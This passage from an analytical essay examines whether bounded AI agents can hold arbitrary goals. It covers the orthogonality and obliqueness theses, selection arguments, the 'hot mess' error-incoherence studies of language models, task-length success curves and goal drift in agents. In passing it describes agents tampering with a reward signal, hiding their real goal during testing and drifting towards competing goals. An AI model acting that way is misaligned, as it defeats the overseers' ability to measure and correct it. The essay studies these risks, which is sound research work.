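The payment argument is the best support for the thesis in the case of bounded agents, because it starts from people and firms, which have limited memory and time but work competently for years on things they don't care about. Paid work is a less useful comparison over long horizons, though. A hired gardener's own goal is money, and the landowner can remind the gardener what the money is for, whereas a gardener who simply wants pears has to remember that goal without help. Pay also depends on what can be measured. A landowner who wants a mature forest in 300 years can't wait for the result before paying anyone, and has to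 reward signs of progress such as healthy saplings. The workers then have a reason to produce healthy saplings, whether or not these ever become a forest.

### Armstrong's argument that such agents are physically possible

Armstrong defends a narrower thesis that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient. It also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check each time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* makes a similar restriction with the phrase "any compact goal". What counts as compact depends on the agent, since a data centre can easily store a goal that takes a gigabyte to describe, but a thermostat can't.

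Armstrong begins with AIXI, which can pursue any measurable goal if its reward signal tracks that goal. AIXI can't exist, so Armstrong imagines giving an agent with similar powers the task of designing an agent that could run in the real universe and would achieve a goal G as well as possible. If the designer succeeds, an efficient agent with goal G is physically possible, so anyone who denies that such an agent can exist has to say the designer would fail. They also have to say that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. Since a society is itself a physical system that pursues goals, they must also say that no society could pursue G effectively, however much it wanted to.

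The thought experiment about the imaginary designer doesn't establish that the best agent for each goal is intelligent, or that equal hardware allows equal competence for all goals. For any goal, the designer would find the best program that a given machine can run, but that program may be no more intelligent than the pear-growing calendar, and for the hash goal every program is about equally bad. The point about societies is more persuasive, because human groups are real bounded agents that have pursued a huge variety of goals.

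Armstrong also describes how to build an agent with an arbitrary goal G out of bounded parts. One part is a capable planner that cares only about some internal reward. The other part measures progress towards G and rewards the planner accordingly. This second part doesn't have to be intelligent, but it must be able to measure that progress, so the problem of the 300-year forest arises again within the agent.

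For agents more intelligent than humans, Armstrong suggests connecting a human-level agent with goal G to an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. The agent asks what each option would lead to and picks the best one for G. Over a long horizon there are too many plans to ask about one by one, so the Oracle would have to find promising plans as well as evaluate them. Armstrong argues that any superintelligence needs this general ability to plan, and that it would be strange if the ability worked only for certain goals.

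Armstrong doesn't regard these arguments as proof for agents that people could build. They are strongest against the idea that all superintelligent agents will converge on a few goals. Armstrong concedes that they are weaker against what he calls incompleteness, the possibility that large categories of goals are out of reach. Incompleteness is more relevant here because a limit on memory or measurement could exclude a whole category of goals without favouring any of the rest.

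### From unbounded agents to bounded ones

The proofs that agents can have any goal use agents with unlimited computation. Yudkowsky points out that explicit formulas exist for agents that are larger than their environments and optimise any utility function the designer supplies. These formulas refute the claim that every possible mind must end up with the same values.

Arguments from ideal agents establish much less about bounded agents. Christiano considers them the only robust arguments for the thesis, but objects that they have no bearing on efficiency. Jessica Taylor similarly objects in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that they assume extreme intelligence from the start. It also isn't surprising that the formulas work for any utility function, because classical decision theory assumes that knowledge and values are independent, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes.

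AIXI-tl has a finite computing budget, but according to Yudkowsky it can still care only about its sensory data, such as a reward signal. There is no easy way to make it want diamonds or pears to exist. Yudkowsky doesn't count this against the thesis, which requires only that some design can have the goal. But it weakens Armstrong's first step, because an agent that wants a reward for pears would be just as satisfied getting the reward by tampering with the signal.

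Researchers have also designed agents that can reason about themselves and keep their goals. As of early 2017, the latest designs needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 10 takes about 10^308. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must believe that researchers can make these designs efficient for that goal but not for paperclips. This is a good reply to someone who expects a single outcome, but it doesn't address the more modest suspicion that some goals will need more computation than others.

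Christiano suggests one way this could happen. Suppose an agent devotes only a billionth of its storage to its goal, spread evenly, and the goal takes 1,000 bits to describe. Then any part of the agent with less than 10^12 bits of storage is too small to contain the goal, so it has to work the same way whatever the goal is. If good performance requires these smaller parts to reflect the goal, complex goals will take up more of the agent's resources than simple ones. A short pointer, such as "whatever is written in the envelope", could replace a long description, but even the pointer may be longer than the descriptions of the simplest goals.

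### What would count against the thesis

Yudkowsky says that an agent is as tractable as its goal, and he counts only the search for actions that achieve the goal in the outside world as part of the goal's difficulty. The thesis would be contradicted, he says, if some goals but not others made it especially hard for an agent to keep pursuing them or to work out what kind of successor would share them. If supporters could instead count every problem as part of the goal's difficulty, the thesis would be true by definition.

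Bostrom describes a case in which limited resources give an agent a reason to change its own goal. Suppose one detail of a goal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever affecting a decision, and would then make a difference of 5 units of utility. Keeping the detail is worth 0.0005 units on average. If using its memory for something else would add 0.001 units, the agent does better to delete the detail. An agent with unlimited memory would not have this reason to change its goal, since it would never need to free up space.

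Christiano thinks there is a significant chance, though it is not the most likely outcome, that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful bounded agents. An agent that keeps retraining its own parts has to check them against something, and it may be able to check them properly only against its sensory data. In that case, goals about the outside world, including most of what people care about, would not last.

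*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible but argues that it would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changed. It might then lose to rivals whose goals needed no such translation. The essay doesn't estimate how much computation the translation would take. The strong form would be only technically false if translation took a millionth of the agent's computation, but if it took half, the choice of goal would greatly affect how capable a bounded agent could be.

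## The view that limits shape which goals an agent can have

Jessica Taylor argues that intelligence and goals can't be fully separated in real agents, because the thinking that improves an agent's beliefs also changes some of its values. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which treats the two as separate parts of an agent, so that a designer could in principle replace one without altering the other.

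Taylor's obliqueness thesis lies between two simpler positions. Under the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, goals are independent of intelligence. Under what she calls the diagonality thesis, which she bases on the work of the philosopher Nick Land, all final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor argues that both are false. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but different agents can still end up with different ones. Her rough guess is 3 degrees on a scale from 0 (complete convergence) to 90 (complete independence), while one of her readers suggested 60. Taylor admits that it is unclear what such a number would measure.

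Taylor's claim concerns which agents tend to exist. She interprets the strong form of the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent's program should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. If some goals need much less extra code than others of similar complexity, agents with those goals will be more common. The other agents would still be possible, so this is compatible with Bostrom's original claim. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people often defend the modest claim that any combination is possible and then reason as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated. Taylor's arguments count mainly against this stronger view.

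### Consistent preferences require computation

Expected utility theory assumes that an agent's preferences are never circular. Taylor points out that maximising expected utility in a complex environment is intractable, so agents with little computing power cannot be assumed to have such consistent preferences. More intelligent agents tend to acquire them, because circular preferences lead to losses. A gardener who prefers pear trees to plums, plums to apples and apples to pears will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original tree and less money. The structure of an agent's preferences therefore depends on its intelligence, which contradicts the strong form. Taylor thinks this also casts some doubt on the weak form, since very inconsistent preferences limit how intelligent an agent can be.

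Limited computation makes a simple goal easier to hold consistently than one that weighs many things against each other. If outcomes differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million of them and about 5 × 10^11 pairs to compare, so a weak agent that judges each pair separately will almost certainly contradict itself somewhere. An agent that cares only about the number of pears avoids this problem, because ranking outcomes by a number can't lead it to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

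But the pressure towards consistency affects only the form of a goal, since nobody can exploit an agent that consistently wants pears, paperclips or sand. An agent may also have a definite goal and still choose inconsistently because it calculates badly. *A Theorem for the Frequently Irrational* supports this by showing how to assign degrees of belief and utilities to agents that don't consistently maximise expected utility. Taylor's assumption about highly intelligent agents is also open to question, because *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* raises the possibility that capable minds could develop stably without ever acquiring a fixed utility function.

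### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor also argues that an agent's choices don't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Let P(w) be the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world w, and let U(a, w) be the utility of taking action a in that state. The agent picks the action that maximises Σ P(w)·U(a, w). Now take any feature of the world, such as a wet year, and let k(w) be 2 in states that have the feature and 1 in all others. A second agent has these beliefs and values:

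P′(w) = P(w)·k(w) / N and U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / k(w),

where N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When the second agent calculates expected utility, k cancels out:

Σ P′(w)·U′(a, w) = (1/N)·Σ P(w)·U(a, w).

Because N is positive and the same for every action, both agents rank all actions identically. Here is an example with two gardeners:

| | Chance of a wet year | Hard pruning: utility if wet / dry | Light pruning: utility if wet / dry | Expected utility: hard / light |
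|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gardener | 1/2 | 10 / 2 | 6 / 5 | 6 / 5.5 |
| Second gardener | 2/3 | 5 / 2 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 3.67 |

Both gardeners prune hard, but the second thinks wet years are more likely and cares half as much about what happens in them. This is an example of belief-value duality. Almost nobody thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, so Taylor infers that if observers can redescribe beliefs as values, values are probably not independent of intelligence either. She considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency.

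Abram Demski, a co-author of the paper on bounded inductive agents, describes a more general version in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* and credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Demski draws each event as an arrow, with its probability as the horizontal component and its probability times its expected utility as the vertical component. Better events have steeper arrows, and rotating the diagram by a suitable angle leaves their order unchanged.

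In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between two paths without knowing which of two equally likely worlds is real. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller goes left. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller still goes left, but now holds the very strange belief that going left lowers the probability of the world with the golden city to about 25 percent and going right raises it to about 69 percent, as if the choice of path were evidence about where the city is.

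Some of Demski's readers doubted that the rotation is more than a mathematical trick. One noted that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had justified probabilities from conditions on coherent belief, without mentioning utility. The two gardeners' forecasts can also be checked against weather records, independently of their choices. If half of all years are wet, the second gardener's honest forecasts will be wrong. The orthogonality thesis also requires only one accurate description in which the goal stays fixed while beliefs improve, and the existence of other descriptions doesn't rule that one out.

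Taylor replies similarly to the payment argument. Yudkowsky asks people to imagine aliens paying them for paperclips, which replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief about aliens. More intelligent people would revise that belief as they learned which aliens keep their promises and what those aliens count as a paperclip, so Taylor expects the corresponding desire to change too. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no belief about aliens to revise, but it still has to decide what counts as a paperclip.

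### Values inside a logical inductor

Taylor's best formal example is logical induction, a market-based method of assigning probabilities to unproved claims. These probabilities don't divide into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed. Some mathematical claims are undecidable (neither they nor their negations can be proved), and different logical inductors can settle on different probabilities for them, which makes these probabilities resemble values. But they still change in predictable ways as the inductor makes them consistent with its other probabilities, and it is hard to tell in advance which claims are undecidable.

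If a designer adds symbols for utility to the inductor's language, its judgements about what is good will change in the same way. Suppose the inductor gives a probability of 0.7 to pears being better than plums, 0.7 to plums being better than apples, and 0.9 to apples being better than pears. At most two of these claims can be true. A trader that sells one share in each claim receives $2.30 and pays out at most $2, so the prices must fall. At least one judgement must change, but consistency doesn't determine which, so two inductors could end up with different preferences.

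The example depends on storing the goal as a set of uncertain claims. A designer could instead define utility as the number of pears and use the inductor only to estimate how many pears each action would produce. Critics also reply that if a goal depends on an undecidable claim, the difficulty lies in the goal, and the strong form already allows for that. Taylor answers that even with a fixed goal, the inductor's beliefs would not fully converge, so two agents with the same utility function could still pursue different outcomes. She adds that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to find a standard probabilistic model with the same properties. Such a model might have let a designer fix the value-like part in advance.

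People's values seem to change with thought too. Taylor's example is that some people give up their caution about small bets once they see what it implies about larger ones. She doubts that they are only learning new facts while keeping the same values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) shows that decision theory can represent such changes. It extends the framework behind Demski's rotation to agents that refine their values, and proves a counterpart of the theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off on average. A rational agent may therefore have reason to welcome such changes, although a gardener who first wanted pears might still end up wanting something else.

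### Goals that reuse existing concepts

An agent can describe a goal more briefly if it already has the right concepts. Suppose a gardening agent uses 1,000 concepts to understand its surroundings, and "pear" is one of them. It can pick out that concept with about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. An agent that has never needed the concept might have to store a 10,000-bit definition, so adding the same goal would take a thousand times as much memory. Taylor concludes that some combinations of mind and goal are more natural than others. She expects paperclips to appeal most to agents of roughly human intelligence, because more intelligent agents would describe the world in terms that make paperclips an awkward category.

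Simple minds can't have some goals. Taylor notes that animals that can't do mathematics don't value elegant proofs the way mathematicians do, and that animals below a certain brain complexity are unlikely to have the values of social species. A commenter on *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* argues that this alone refutes the orthogonality thesis, because a world model can be too simple to represent some goals. This refutes a version of the thesis without exceptions, but Bostrom had already made an exception for minds too simple to hold a given goal.

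A longer description matters much less for larger agents, since 10,000 bits is little more than a kilobyte. Acting on the goal can still be hard, because an agent may have to do a lot of planning before it can use its knowledge.

### Planning afresh or relying on habit

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a separate argument based on the computation used in planning. His argument concerns only orthogonality at runtime, the idea that a single agent could switch to any goal while operating. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, the idea that someone could build an agent for any goal.

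An agent that can switch freely between goals needs a world model, a planner and a goal that work as separate parts. Given a new goal, it uses the same model to predict the consequences of its actions but ranks those consequences differently. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge calls this direct optimisation, because the agent works out its answer on the spot. An agent that relies on amortised computation learns a rule from many solved problems and applies it to new ones. A chess program that searches directly needs only the rules of the game and a lot of computation, whereas one that relies on amortised computation must first be trained on millions of games.

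Millidge gives no figures, but round numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each step and plans 10 steps ahead, so planning one decision from scratch means checking 10^10 sequences. To learn a rule, it solves 1,000 such problems, which takes 10^13 checks. Each later use of the rule takes as much computation as a million checks.

| Decisions made with the same goal | Planning each one afresh | Learning a rule and using it |
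|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| 1,000 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^13 |

Over a million decisions, the learned rule takes about 900 times less computation than planning each decision afresh. If the agent's goal changes completely every 100 decisions and it has to learn a new rule each time, learning takes ten times more computation than planning. An agent with limited computation therefore does best to stick to a few goals and learn rules that suit them. Millidge notes that some agents also learn only the facts about the world that affect their current reward, so they lack information that a different goal would require.

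The penalty for switching goals depends on the environment. If the gardener's tree had 1,000 visible states, dynamic programming could produce a complete 10-step policy for a new goal with about 10 × 10 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^8 multiplications, so switching would take very little computation. Millidge likewise treats how much efficiency an agent must give up for flexibility as an open question.

Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, and Millidge agreed that "orthogonality" was not the best name for his subject. His argument shows that an agent's past restricts which goals it can adopt with little computation. It gives no reason to think that an agent built for pears needs less computation than one built for paperclips, since both can form habits. The restriction from an agent's past can also be loose, because, as one reader pointed out, AI models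 trained on large amounts of human text can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have.

People get much of the benefit of both methods. Millidge cites research in cognitive science showing that they rely on habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, but can plan directly when a task is new and they have the energy. A gardener can prune out of habit for years and still stop to think when the landowner offers to buy the orchard. If the agent in the table planned directly for one decision in 100 and used its rule for the rest, a million decisions would take about 1.1 × 10^14 checks, roughly a ninetieth of what planning them all directly would take. Someone who adopts a new goal can plan the important steps directly, but many smaller steps will still follow habits formed for the old goal.

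### Selection among competing agents

Agents with different goals may also compete for resources. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an early version of the argument from selection, argues that an AI that puts no resources into making paperclips gets better at surviving than one that makes them, and eventually displaces it. The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace develops the idea in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the 2026 essay on the burden of translating a goal into new concepts. According to lumpenspace, agents that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world better for their own sake have an advantage over agents that value something narrow. Selection should therefore favour goals that promote capability, which need not include concern for people.

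Repeated competition can turn a small handicap into a large one. Suppose two groups of agents start with equal resources and reinvest them every round, but one group loses 5 percent each time to the demands of its goal. After 100 rounds, it has about 0.6 percent (0.95^100) of its rival's resources. In Christiano's single contest, by contrast, a 5 percent gap hardly mattered. If the loss is only one part in a million per round, however, the group needs almost 700,000 rounds to fall to half its rival's resources. The argument therefore depends on the size of the handicap.

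The handicap could be close to zero if, as Yudkowsky argues, a paperclip maker would pursue capability as a means to making paperclips, because it could put off making any until it had won. Taylor considers a similar agent that improves itself for most of the universe's history and turns to paperclips only near the end. In lumpenspace's view, this shows that such an agent could compete for a while, but not that its goal would survive the changes it made to itself.

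Competition doesn't always reward intelligence either. Thinking takes resources that an agent could use to reproduce, and one commenter on the essay pointed to ants, which thrive because they fit their surroundings well. Large numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly might outcompete a few brilliant ones. In reply, lumpenspace said that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is plausible where ants and people want the same land, but most ants live in niches that people have no reason to take over.

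Selection also stops if one agent defeats all the others, and lumpenspace regards this as the most serious objection. An agent with a narrow goal would have to win only once. lumpenspace answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. But an agent that wants paperclips can do all of these things, and with no rivals left, it could survive even if it were somewhat inefficient.

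## The view that long tasks make bounded agents incoherent

Supporters of the orthogonality and obliqueness theses disagree about which goals capable agents have, but both mostly assume that such agents pursue their goals consistently. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned this in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. According to the theory, more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so a single goal explains less of what they do. If this also holds for artificial agents, one that fails at an eight-year project is more likely to have made unrelated mistakes than to have worked steadily towards a different goal.

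Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey in which one group ranked AI models, well-known humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent.

The survey recorded impressions, and its questions covered more than one property. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the theory, notes that Sohl-Dickstein asked how well a single utility function or a consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour, and also whether the entity undermines itself. A thermostat does well on the first question because it has only one thing to do, while a large company does badly because it has thousands of projects, even if they rarely interfere with each other. Someone who repeatedly makes and abandons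 the same resolution does badly on the second. Only self-undermining behaviour hinders a distant goal, because unrelated pursuits such as playing the violin and breeding dogs don't stop a gardener from growing pears.

### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced these impressions with measurements of language models, AI systems that produce text and can also operate software. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

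Error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, with both summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose three gardeners each try four times to name the best day for picking pears:

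| | Days late on each attempt | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always late | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Erratic | −1, 3, −1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Nearly perfect | −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since surpassed. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. For software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each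 attempt passed. For open-ended safety questions, which have no correct answer to measure bias against, they measured only how much the answers varied.

### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer or that took more actions. This held for every model and task they measured, though the slopes differed. On software repairs, error-incoherence started lowest for o3-mini but rose most steeply, while for o4-mini it started higher and rose less.

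Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. One commenter on RobertM's critique called the result trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason to expect them to make a model pursue a wrong goal more consistently. But mistakes can be consistent too. Suppose a model passes a single software check with probability q. Its error is 1 − q and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is q. If harder tasks only lowered q, error-incoherence would fall. The rise on SWE-bench means that on longer tasks, a larger share of the failures were on checks that the model sometimes passed.

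Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but other explanations remain. On some questions, a long argument may be able to make several answers plausible where a short one could support only one, whichever model is answering. A model may also reason for longer because it is already undecided.

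In the experiment that comes closest to testing whether long reasoning causes incoherence, Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets. Accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So although long reasoning is a good sign that a model's errors will be scattered, the experiments give little reason to think that it causes the scatter.

### The mixed effect of scale

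The original theory predicts that more intelligent agents will be less coherent. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, larger models' remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. RobertM points out that in another family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, a much weaker result than the survey seemed to show.

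Hägele and colleagues found a clearer effect of size in an artificial task. They trained small models to find the lowest point of a mathematical valley that curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The training data paired positions in the valley with the step that a standard optimisation method would take from each. In the test, the models had to continue from wherever their own previous steps had taken them. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

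RobertM replies that the small models were biased because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal. A commenter who defends the paper considers the experiment at least some evidence that models learn the right target first. The experiment is weak evidence about agents in general, because every training example had the same correct objective and the models had no competing one to learn.

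Averaging several attempts makes a model more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the erratic gardener in the table averaged 16 independent guesses, variance would fall from 4 to 0.25, total error from 5 to 1.25 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. The gardener can average guesses but not actions, because a tree can't be restored and pruned again. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about agents whose actions are hard to reverse. Voting on each small subtask before acting avoids part of the problem.

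### Whether the measure captures coherence

RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense, because it describes an agent's errors without counting them. The nearly perfect gardener scores 1, the worst possible score, while a gardener who is three days late every year scores 0. A rock, which always does the same thing, is perfectly coherent by this standard. An agent that outperformed people at everything could therefore have higher error-incoherence than they do and still pursue its goals more effectively.

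Another commenter adds that varied behaviour is sometimes the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player must choose at random to avoid being exploited, so their moves vary between games even though their aim stays the same. RobertM also objects that the paper largely ignores deception. An agent that hid its real goal during testing would show no consistent error for researchers to measure.

The paper's defender answers that scattered errors are still evidence against one danger, that of a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal. Such an agent should fail in the same way each time, like the agent in an earlier video game experiment that had learned to run to the right instead of looking for a coin. If the failures of capable models are scattered, they probably have some other cause. But the defender considers this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

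Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Among all the possible systems that produce a sequence of states, as a language model does, only a vanishingly small fraction optimise a fixed objective. RobertM quotes a reply by the language model Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and developers train models to complete long tasks.

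In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism and proposed the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The author also mentioned two kinds of coherence that the paper hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are connected. The second is important for distant goals. Suppose an agent misunderstands its task in a different way at the start of each attempt, then works consistently towards the wrong result. Its error-incoherence would be high, even though every attempt looked like the steady pursuit of a goal.

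The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post presents the results more cautiously, as one piece of evidence about how future AI will fail. The paper's abstract still predicts that future AIs will sometimes cause accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The experiments support this prediction much less than they support the finding about length.

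Hägele and colleagues themselves describe a case where they would expect consistent errors. If designers reward the wrong thing, an agent that learns well will do the wrong thing every time. As models improve and their other errors shrink, these consistent errors may come to make up most of the total. The landowner who wants a mature forest but pays for healthy saplings has this problem, which gets worse as the workers become more competent.

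### How errors accumulate

A more general argument for the same view doesn't depend on any particular measure of coherence. If an agent must complete n steps in a row without being able to repair mistakes, and each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^n. With p = 0.99, the agent gets through 69 steps about half the time. Over the gardener's 416 weekly steps, its chance of success is 1.5 percent.

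The same formula also gives grounds for optimism, because each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. At p = 0.999, the agent has a 66 percent chance of completing 416 steps and a 50 percent chance of completing 693. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1 percent and repairs none. The gardener can repair most mistakes, for example by giving a tree more water the week after it got none.

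If this argument is right, long tasks will often fail, but the failures won't necessarily be scattered. Suppose someone is walking across a field in fog. Each step lands off course by a random amount, typically 1 centimetre, and also strays 0.1 centimetres to the left. The random errors partly cancel out, so the variance of their total grows in proportion to the number of steps. The leftward errors always add up, so the square of their total grows with the square of the number of steps.

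| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The walker's error is almost entirely random after one step and almost entirely systematic after 10,000. If the fog lifts and the walker can steer by a landmark, both kinds of error shrink. But steering by the wrong landmark removes the scatter and leads the walker reliably to the wrong place. Hägele and colleagues correctly argue that variance accumulates unless something corrects it, but an uncorrected bias can accumulate faster. So although error-incoherence rose with length in the models and tasks they tested, it could fall over longer horizons.

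### Constant and changing hazards

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation nonprofit METR defined a task's length as the time human experts need to complete it. AI agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, and length predicted their success well. METR's explanation was that agents struggle more with putting together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

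Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. It assumes that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, in human working time. This is p^n for continuous time. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

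Success then declines exponentially with task length, and h is the agent's half-life. For 80 percent success, a task can be only 0.32 times as long as h, and for 99 percent, only about one sixty-ninth as long. An agent that succeeds on half of all 12-hour tasks would reach 80 percent on tasks of just under four hours and 99 percent on tasks of about ten minutes.

A constant hazard fit later data less well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes analyses that replace t/h with (t/h)^κ, where a κ below 1 makes success fall more slowly on long tasks. One analysis found a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. At ten times the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.1 percent, a κ of 0.7 gives 3 percent and a κ of 0.37 gives 20 percent. Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard probably isn't constant and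 that it declines as a task goes on.

A declining hazard would make long tasks more feasible, because an agent that survived the early stages would become steadily less likely to fail. But Zhao proves that these curves can't establish that the hazard declines. Suppose that at every length half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard in each task is constant. Yet across all tasks, success falls by 28 percent when the length rises from zero to one hour, and by only 7 percent when it rises from ten hours to eleven, because by then the agent is already failing almost all the hard tasks.

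Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. The curve for two successes should therefore be the ordinary curve with all lengths halved. If the hazard rises within tasks, the lengths shrink by a factor of less than two, and if it falls, they shrink by more. In an earlier version of METR's data, Zhao found factors reliably below two for all five frontier models, which points to a rising hazard. In a newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

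Zhao's conclusion rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Attempts run at the same time on the same equipment may succeed or fail together, which would make the hazard seem to rise when it doesn't. The same pattern appears if human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

Zhao cites a figure that bears directly on the hot mess theory. In 83 percent of cases, a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, this should have happened only about 60 percent of the time. So whether a model fails a given task is fairly predictable, but it could still make a different mistake in each failed attempt.

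### Losing accuracy and losing the goal

Experiments that follow a single long task step by step avoid the problem of comparing different tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a table that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. This tests only execution, because the model needs no plan and no knowledge of its own.

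Accuracy per step still declined as the task went on, so p^n with a fixed p would have overestimated the chance of completing it. Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors on later ones. Larger models could continue for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn, but size alone didn't remove the effect of earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected by those errors.

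Goal drift is a change over time in the goal that an agent acts on, unlike arithmetic errors, which leave the goal intact. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then placed them in situations that pushed them towards a competing one. All the models drifted to some degree, but the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the record of the task became longer.

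Goal drift doesn't have to look incoherent. If an agent always drifts towards the same competing goal, its errors count as bias, and its error-incoherence is low. It may pursue the new goal competently. A gardener who comes to care more about the tree's shade than its pears will prune for shade every winter, and the crop will fail for the same reason each year. The experiment has little bearing on drift over decades or centuries, because it kept the agent's original instructions in the record and ran for only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

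### Longer tasks and harder judgements

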